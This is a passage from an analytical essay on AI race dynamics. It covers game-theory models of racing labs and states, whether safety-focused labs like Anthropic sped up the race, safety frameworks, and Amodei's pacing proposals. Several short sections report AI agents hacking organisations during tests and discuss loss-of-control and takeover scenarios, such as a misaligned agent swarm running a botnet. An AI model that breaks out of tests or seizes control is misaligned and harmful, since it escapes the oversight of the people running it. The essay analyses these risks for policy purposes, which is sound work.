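In the 2013 model, adding teams raises the danger if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and also if no team knows any, even its own. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent with full knowledge, and from 50 to 80 per cent with none.

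However, extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Under these conditions, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows it has to cut corners. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the case. Knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot.

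*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In its model, two companies can speed up or slow down at any time, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research. If the companies can hide new models for a while, they find it harder to keep to a safe pace, because one can build up a lead before the other responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information only to work out how much risk they need to take. Real labs watch one another's releases and react, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them.

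In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how the number of labs affects their speed. Gan explains that each lab keeps the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

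The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions Gan took from a published scenario, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The more useful finding is that extra labs make each lab race harder, at least if the new labs don't add to the total danger simply by existing. If they do, the labs may devote less of their computing power to research, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

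### Should a careful lab enter?

These effects matter to anyone thinking of founding a lab because it would be safer than the others. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a bad outcome without the new lab, whether that means losing control of AGI or a worse actor winning. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the new lab enters, it wins a third of the time, and the chance of a bad outcome is then only 15 per cent. In the other two-thirds of cases, one of the existing labs wins, and the extra competition has raised the risk by *x* percentage points. The overall risk is

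⅓ × 15 + ⅔ × (30 + *x*) = 25 + ⅔*x*.

This is below 30 only if *x* is less than 7.5. So a lab that is twice as safe as its competitors does harm if it adds more than 7.5 points to their risk.

Founders have reasons to misjudge each number, usually in their own favour. The people who start labs tend to be the most confident of winning, since those who see the same evidence and expect to lose mostly don't try. If the new lab's real chance of winning is one in ten, *x* has to be below about 1.7.

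They may also judge their own lab's risk by their intentions. They picture themselves testing a system for as long as necessary, and forget that a competitor might be two months behind. If their real risk is 25 per cent rather than 15, *x* has to be below 2.5.

The extra risk *x* is the hardest to estimate, because it arises inside other companies, and nobody can observe what those companies would have done without the newcomer. When a competitor cuts its testing short, the newcomer's founders can easily blame the competitor's recklessness and overlook their own part in the decision.

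Even founders who get these numbers right can leave everyone worse off if several reason the same way. Suppose there are two existing labs, every lab is equally likely to win, and each new lab adds 6 points to the risk at every other lab. A single entrant lowers the overall risk from 30 to 29 per cent. If three founders each make this calculation and assume the other two will stay out, all three will enter and there will be five labs. The risk will then be 27 per cent at each new lab and 48 per cent at each old one, so the overall risk will be about 35 per cent.

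Independent judgement can also go wrong. Suppose entry would do harm, and ten possible founders each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one enters is then 89 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act alone, the least cautious member tends to decide for everyone. A founder who notices that other careful people have considered and rejected the same plan should take that as evidence against it.

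### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states put survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that anyone who believes all this should expect a race between states to defeat its own purpose by leading to war, loss of control or the concentration of power at home.

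If an American project were about to leave China defenceless, China would have a reason to attack the project first, perhaps with a cyber attack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but the project would need enormous data centres, which are hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

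Their argument about loss of control also starts from the decisive advantage. To get one, a state needs AI that improves too fast for its rivals to catch up. That speed leaves researchers very little time to check whether the methods that controlled the last system still work on the next one. A system that could defeat every other country's army could probably also defeat its owner's.

If the state keeps control of the system, the few people who direct it could still turn it against their own democracy, and a rushed, secret project leaves little time to design checks on them.

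The argument about war is the least certain of the three. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. A government might also take superintelligence seriously enough to spend billions on it but not to risk a nuclear war. The argument about loss of control is harder to reject, because it follows from the same rapid progress that is supposed to make winning the race decisive.

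### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice for each side whatever its rival does. In the example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, State A's score is listed first, and only the ranking of the scores matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
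| State A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is so dangerous that even a state that races while others hold back does badly, because it may start a war, lose control of its system or lose its own democracy. They call this situation a trust dilemma.

| Trust dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

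If State B holds back, State A should now hold back, because a payoff of 10 is better than 2. But if State B races, State A should still race, because 1 is better than 0. Both states prefer mutual restraint and have no reason to break it as long as each trusts the other.

With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make restraint possible. That conclusion depends heavily on the scores. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

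Other researchers reject the trust dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because a disaster would hurt both sides, it cancels out of each side's decision and the fear of coming second dominates. This is right if the danger is the same whatever a state does. But if two states could cut the chance of disaster from 30 to 5 per cent by both holding back, it would not cancel out when they compared restraint with racing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value being ahead of their rival more than absolute safety. States with those priorities would race, but researchers dispute whether states have them.

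Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that the game depends on how bad loss of control would be. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that a state that pauses has none. Score a safe victory as 1, a rival's safe victory as 0 and a disaster as −*C*. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

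- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each is better off pausing even if the other races.

When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for the two companies they study, which always race when the risk is low, may race or slow down when it is moderate, and always slow down when it is high. People who disagree about which dilemma states face therefore largely disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be.

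### How a race can help the rival

Joining a race can raise the chance that the worse actor comes first, because fear of a race can help to start one. This matters for the inequality behind premise 6, where it is natural to assume that joining lowers that chance. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. Suppose China has a 10 per cent chance of coming first while it concentrates on using AI in its factories. If an American crash programme meant to reduce that chance frightened China into starting its own, the chance might rise to 20 per cent, even though the Americans had also sped up.

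Being overtaken is one part of their "triple risk", along with war and loss of control. In their account, war could start without anyone planning to attack a data centre. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each overestimate their own strength and go to war expecting to win. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might also let machines decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Even if the fear were unfounded, it could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

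Aschenbrenner's case for racing was that a country with a long lead can give up part of it to improve safety. The 2013 model partly supports this, because a leader with twice the lead can be twice as safe. But a country that speeds up doesn't gain a longer lead if its rival speeds up just as much. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration, which has said it wants global dominance in AI, would use a lead to improve safety.

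### Influence on other builders

The teams in the 2013 model affect one another only by competing. A real lab can also publish a safety test or a way to detect deception, and other labs can use it. This could make *x* negative. If competition adds 6 points to the other labs' risk but the newcomer's methods remove 10, *x* is −4, and entry lowers the overall risk from 30 to about 22 per cent.

Even enemies have reasons to share such methods. As Rendall and colleagues note, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

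This reply could support premise 6 only if labs must join the race to have this influence. A university or a government institute can publish a safety test without building a frontier model. The founders would have to show that they could not have developed their methods, or persuaded anyone to use them, from outside the race. Going slowly to set an example may not achieve much either. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way. Whether the safety-focused labs have made others safer is an empirical question.

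### A rival who doesn't see the danger

In the trust dilemma, both sides understand that a race could destroy them. A rival that believes superintelligence would bring supremacy, but not that anyone could lose control of it, will race no matter what others do. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such differences in belief.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows the strength of this reply. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead, despite the risk to humanity.

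But the example works only because 10 is less than 20. If the chance of losing control were 30 per cent, the same government should hold back, however reckless its rival was. So anyone who uses this reply needs evidence about both the size of the danger and the rival's beliefs.

Those beliefs can also change. A government that knows of a serious failure in its own AI systems can show the evidence to its rival, which has good reason to avoid the same failure. Convincing the rival is harder during a race, because it may suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down.

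## Did the safety-focused labs reduce the risk or speed up the race?

Some of the harshest critics of OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the AI safety movement, which helped to staff and fund both companies. They compare the movement to an environmental movement whose members keep founding oil companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. People who distrusted DeepMind founded OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI founded Anthropic, so there were three well-funded labs instead of one. Each lab recruited researchers who worried about AI and raised early money from people who shared that worry, then turned to big technology companies for the money it needed to keep up.

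The harshest critics call Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists" who repeatedly chose to do things that sped up AI and gave poor safety reasons for them. If they are right, premise 6 (that a lab helps more by joining the race than it hurts by speeding it up) was false for the labs that have relied on it most. To test the charge, we have to ask what other companies would have done without these labs.

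### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Dario Amodei helped lead the work at OpenAI on GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), models that learned to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In January 2020, ten researchers, including Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The paper showed that performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, which gave anyone with enough money a reason to train larger models.

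In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once to give OpenAI as long a lead as possible, while some of his colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build the model, GPT-3, quickly but delay its release to leave time to make it safe. But OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers two weeks after it published the research.

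Other companies were already building bigger models. Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one about twice that size, with 17 billion, six months later. At that pace, another company would have built a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, in about October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. This estimate may well understate OpenAI's effect, because Nvidia had copied GPT-2's design. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, but the leaders of Google and Meta were not yet willing to commit heavily to them. A reasonable guess is that GPT-3 came one to two years earlier than a model of its size would have without OpenAI, though nobody can be very sure.

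Some people at OpenAI thought AGI would be safer if it came early. If researchers hold back while chips get cheaper, they may later be able to scale up a hundredfold in a year, leaving everyone else little time to adapt. Scaling up earlier in smaller steps would avoid this "hardware overhang". The argument has some force, but it leaves out AI's effect on the supply of chips. When large models began to succeed, companies ordered far more chips and manufacturers built more factories, which soon increased the computing power available for scaling up.

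### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red". The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT's release.

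This is the clearest case of one lab making others hurry, because Google already had the technology. It had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 and a 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, in April 2022, but it became willing to release such models to the public only in the winter of 2022.

OpenAI seems to have brought a product like ChatGPT forward by less than a few years, though some critics think it was at least that long. Meta released a public chatbot in August 2022, and Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former Google researchers, opened its own in September. Neither caused anything like the rush that followed ChatGPT, so that rush wasn't bound to happen that winter. But with several companies trying, a hit was likely within a year or two. ChatGPT almost certainly changed Google's behaviour, but it is much less certain how long Google would otherwise have waited.

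Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI two years before it released ChatGPT. But they share some of the responsibility for its effect on the race, because its underlying model descended from GPT-3, which they had helped build.

### From holding Claude back to leading

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

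If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, the boom might have started a few months sooner. A frontier lab can choose to wait, as Anthropic did, but its restraint delayed the boom by half a year at most because OpenAI went ahead with its own release.

A month after the release, a leaked Anthropic pitch to investors described plans to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic reported. That October it released a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

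Without Anthropic, many of its researchers would probably have stayed at OpenAI or gone to Google. Those labs would have had more talent but one fewer rival, and it isn't obvious which would have affected the pace of AI development more. Until 2024 Anthropic was mostly catching up, so its effect on that pace was probably small. Since then OpenAI and Google have had to match its models or lose customers.

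Amodei conceded in November 2026 that being ahead also accelerates the field. He has an incentive to deny this, so his admission is good evidence that the effect is real, but he didn't estimate its size. He also wrote in a footnote that a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic can set a good example from second place, it needs another reason to lead, since leading makes others race towards superintelligence too. Amodei's answer is that a company's example has less influence when it is behind. That could justify leading, but only if the benefit of the extra influence outweighs the harm of the extra speed, and he gives no figures for either.

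### Safety frameworks

The best evidence in the labs' defence is the spread of safety frameworks. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

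Even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, credits the policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own.

But METR and governments also helped bring this about. METR helped develop the idea in 2023 and pitched it to the labs. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. So a lab outside the race, or an organization that was not a lab, could have designed the frameworks, and some companies would have adopted them under pressure from governments.

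Unlike METR, Anthropic could follow such a policy while selling a leading model. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Rivals can't easily dismiss a safeguard as impractical when a competitor already uses it. Anthropic (2026) says the cost of these safeguards was reasonable and that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

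Weaker terms can spread in the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic widened an escape clause in its policy so that it could lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The two companies may have adopted these terms independently, since they face the same pressure.

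### Research, regulation and recruits

Published alignment research has had mixed effects. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. OpenAI later applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to GPT-3, and reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The method made models better at following instructions and less likely to say harmful things, but also turned them into products that millions of people wanted. The *Sleeper Agents* study of hidden behaviour is a better example of what a safety-focused lab can contribute, because it does much less to help anyone build a more capable model.

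Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires frontier labs to publish their safety frameworks. A year earlier, it had asked the state to weaken a stricter bill, SB 1047. After the legislature amended that bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complains that Anthropic had used its preference for "surgical" rules against a bill that was already remarkably surgical. OpenAI's record is worse. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

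Amodei says new hires tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and at least one prominent case fits his account. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. But thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

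Safety-focused labs can also make a rival less careful by hiring its cautious researchers. Suppose 20 of the 100 senior researchers at a lab would object to a rushed release, and 15 of them leave for a safer competitor. The lab may promise to do better so that it can hire again, but only five of the objectors are left to hold it to the promise. Leike's departure could have had both effects at OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell which was larger.

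### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards, as PC Gamer reported. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this requirement. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* notes that the board approved the change unanimously. A week earlier, Amodei had admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

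Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had expected clear evidence when a model became dangerous, which would persuade other labs and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, federal action on safety had been slow. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

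Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter, telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", a remark Futurism quoted. He also said that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This applies premise 1 (someone will build AGI whether or not we do) to a single company's safety policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was defensible on balance. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards where the cost was comparable. The old pledge had also given the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might trigger a pause. The two researchers had never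 thought a pause very likely, because of the escape clause.

Their best criticism is that Anthropic changed its default. Under the old policy, it started with strong future safeguards and needed a reason to drop them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. If three evenly matched labs all followed this rule, none would adopt a safeguard that delayed each of them by two months, because each would wait for the others to adopt it first. A race to the top needs one lab to accept a disadvantage before the others do, as Anthropic had offered to do.

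The timing of one change to Anthropic's policy also looks bad. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. The policy it issued two weeks later kept only a higher threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. However, Anthropic had by then started to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, without waiting for them to cross the threshold.

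In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is. The pledge had value because it was supposed to hold when a pause looked unattractive, but Anthropic abandoned it before its most demanding requirements ever applied. Even if the founders were sincere, this shows that outsiders should put little weight on a voluntary promise to stop, including Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

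### Accidents during testing

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first of several such incidents to be disclosed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the others. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked a company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access. In September Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

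Preventing a model that can hack from reaching other people's computers is a fairly basic precaution, and four leading labs failed to do it properly, including the one that most advertises its caution. Competition may have made them careless, but the incidents are only weak evidence of that, because a lab without rivals can also set up a test badly.

The labs differed more in how they disclosed their cases. Anthropic found its three by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Google disclosed its cases about four months after they happened, following questions from the Wall Street Journal. This suggests that Anthropic's culture differs from at least one competitor's, though more in honesty than in prevention.

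### The delays of 2026

In February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. By the end of the year two companies had slowed down without that help. One of them, OpenAI, paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour.

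On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, accepting what he called "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

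Anthropic used the delay for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft.

These delays are the strongest evidence that the leading labs will sometimes give up speed for safety. They also weaken the case Anthropic made in February, since the company slowed down while its competitors carried on. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind, so a six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead without handing it to China.

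Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). We can't tell why from a single day's trading, but the rise casts some doubt on the idea that shareholders will never tolerate a delay.

These delays are still small compared with the acceleration that critics blame on the same people. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to improve later ones. The law Amodei proposes might require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. After he first called for slower progress in September, Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*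 observes.

OpenAI soon matched one promise that Anthropic made in September, to admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic on roughly these terms since mid-October. But thezvi thinks neither company has given evaluators all the access this promise implied, because both have trade secrets to protect.

### The people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger stayed and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

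The two men had similar information and fears but disagreed about whether it helps to be there, which is the dispute over premise 6 inside one company. Coxon's departure is credible because people give up a lot by leaving, but he was describing what the labs are doing now, and we can't infer from that how fast OpenAI and Google would be going if Anthropic had never existed. Those who stay may understand the work better than anyone, but their salaries and shares depend on the answer.

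### What could change the verdict

Nobody can observe a world without OpenAI or Anthropic, but the public evidence makes it likely that OpenAI, with Anthropic's future founders in leading roles, brought the boom in language models forward by a year or more. Anthropic probably also made safety frameworks more common and more detailed than they would otherwise have been. These effects can't simply be weighed against each other, because a lost year of alignment research might have mattered a great deal or hardly at all, and no one has shown how much the frameworks reduce the chance of losing control. The evidence of harm seems stronger than the evidence of benefit for OpenAI, but the balance is much closer for Anthropic, and a fair-minded person could reach either conclusion.

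Internal documents would help most. Evidence that OpenAI brought launches forward because of Claude would support the critics, while evidence that it copied costly safeguards because of Claude would support Amodei. Data on how long labs spend on testing would also help. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some safety testing from months to days. If such cuts regularly follow a competitor's release, especially one of Anthropic's, then competition from a careful lab makes the others less careful.

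Anthropic's six-week delay tests its theory of a race to the top. If OpenAI or Google postpones a training run in early 2027 without a law or accident forcing it to, that would be better evidence for the theory than any so far. If they use the six weeks to get ahead, and Anthropic then cuts its next delay short, the critics will have the stronger argument.

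## Ways to prevent a sole winner without racing to be first

The danger of one state controlling AGI alone is a reason to race only if no safer option would prevent it. Governments could slow the leading labs down while they are still ahead, threaten to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the rest, agree on limits that both sides can check, or build AGI together. But each of these needs an enforcer, and one strong enough to stop a superpower's AI project could itself threaten freedom.

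### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is a bad idea even for the likely winner, but a state that isn't racing, in their sense, can still train and sell advanced models.

They describe five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AGI might take over, or somebody might use an obedient one to seize the world. A rival might start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks might bring down institutions one after another, or competition might lead people to hand over power to AI gradually. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who finds an AI takeover far-fetched still has to consider the other four. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent. Racing makes these dangers more likely because it leaves less time for precautions.

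They also give the best reasons to hurry. AGI could cure diseases, so delaying it could mean more deaths. Alignment researchers may need more capable models to study, in which case slowing AI development would slow their work too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think no opponent is certain to race, and that a state's own choices affect what its opponent does. They would prefer that states cooperate, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence as well. Their case therefore depends on whether those options are available. If China would refuse every agreement and nobody could deter it, racing would still be dangerous, but it might be the least bad choice.

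### Amodei's plan to slow down

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei called for it in September 2026, citing the recent acceleration of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

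He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers can learn from the ways today's models misbehave. This is a fair reply to the worry that slowing AI down also slows alignment research, at least until researchers have learned all they can from existing models.

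His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to what its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because competing companies may not be allowed to make such agreements on their own. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

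In November he proposed five principles for a US law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
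- Companies would have to admit independent evaluators.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could halt training or deployment if they didn't.

States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

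The waiting period is meant to control recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A lab could otherwise put a new model to work on its successor the day training ended. The wait would give people two or three months to look for faults that the model might pass on.

### A year or two of delay, and a lead of months

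Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He accepts that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones without being overtaken. Most measurements put that lead at about seven or eight months.

Suppose an American lab would reach a critical level in January 2028 and the best Chinese lab would reach it seven months later, in August. If the American lab takes an extra year and the Chinese lab doesn't slow down, the Chinese lab gets there five months earlier. If the American lab takes two extra years, it gets there 17 months after the Chinese lab. Waiting periods use up the same lead. If each one delays the next generation by 90 days, gaining a year takes four of them, but two already use up six of the seven months.

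Amodei wants to widen the lead. According to Kumari, he thinks that much the same export controls that Anthropic proposed in May, along with better protection against the theft of model weights, could do this over the next three to five years. That may well be right, but he also fears that a catastrophic swarm could be possible within a year, well before those years are up.

Slowing American labs could slow Chinese ones as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can copy American models and methods, and buy training data once it is cheaper. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. The article cites an estimate that copying through distillation cuts that lead by about half.

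If Chinese labs lost all of this help, a one-year slowdown would be just short enough to preserve the American lead, but a two-year slowdown would be too long. They would lose the help gradually, because they could keep learning from models that were already public. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American labs' computing power or use of AI in research would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer would reduce the lead less, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to copy. But it would do little about accidents inside the labs, because it delays only the models' release.

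Qian found that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough, and she thinks the difficulty is psychological. People told her that the United States needed tighter export controls first so that it could be comfortable with pacing later. Judging by their policies, she writes, their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Without a set number, a wider lead doesn't guarantee a slower pace, so the government could partly meet her objection by choosing one in advance. For example, it might promise that whenever an independent test showed a lead of nine months, the labs would spend three of them on safety.

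Export controls also make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". One Chinese commentator, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to slow China down in the meantime. A government has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects the other side to use it to pull further ahead.

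### Who would control the pace?

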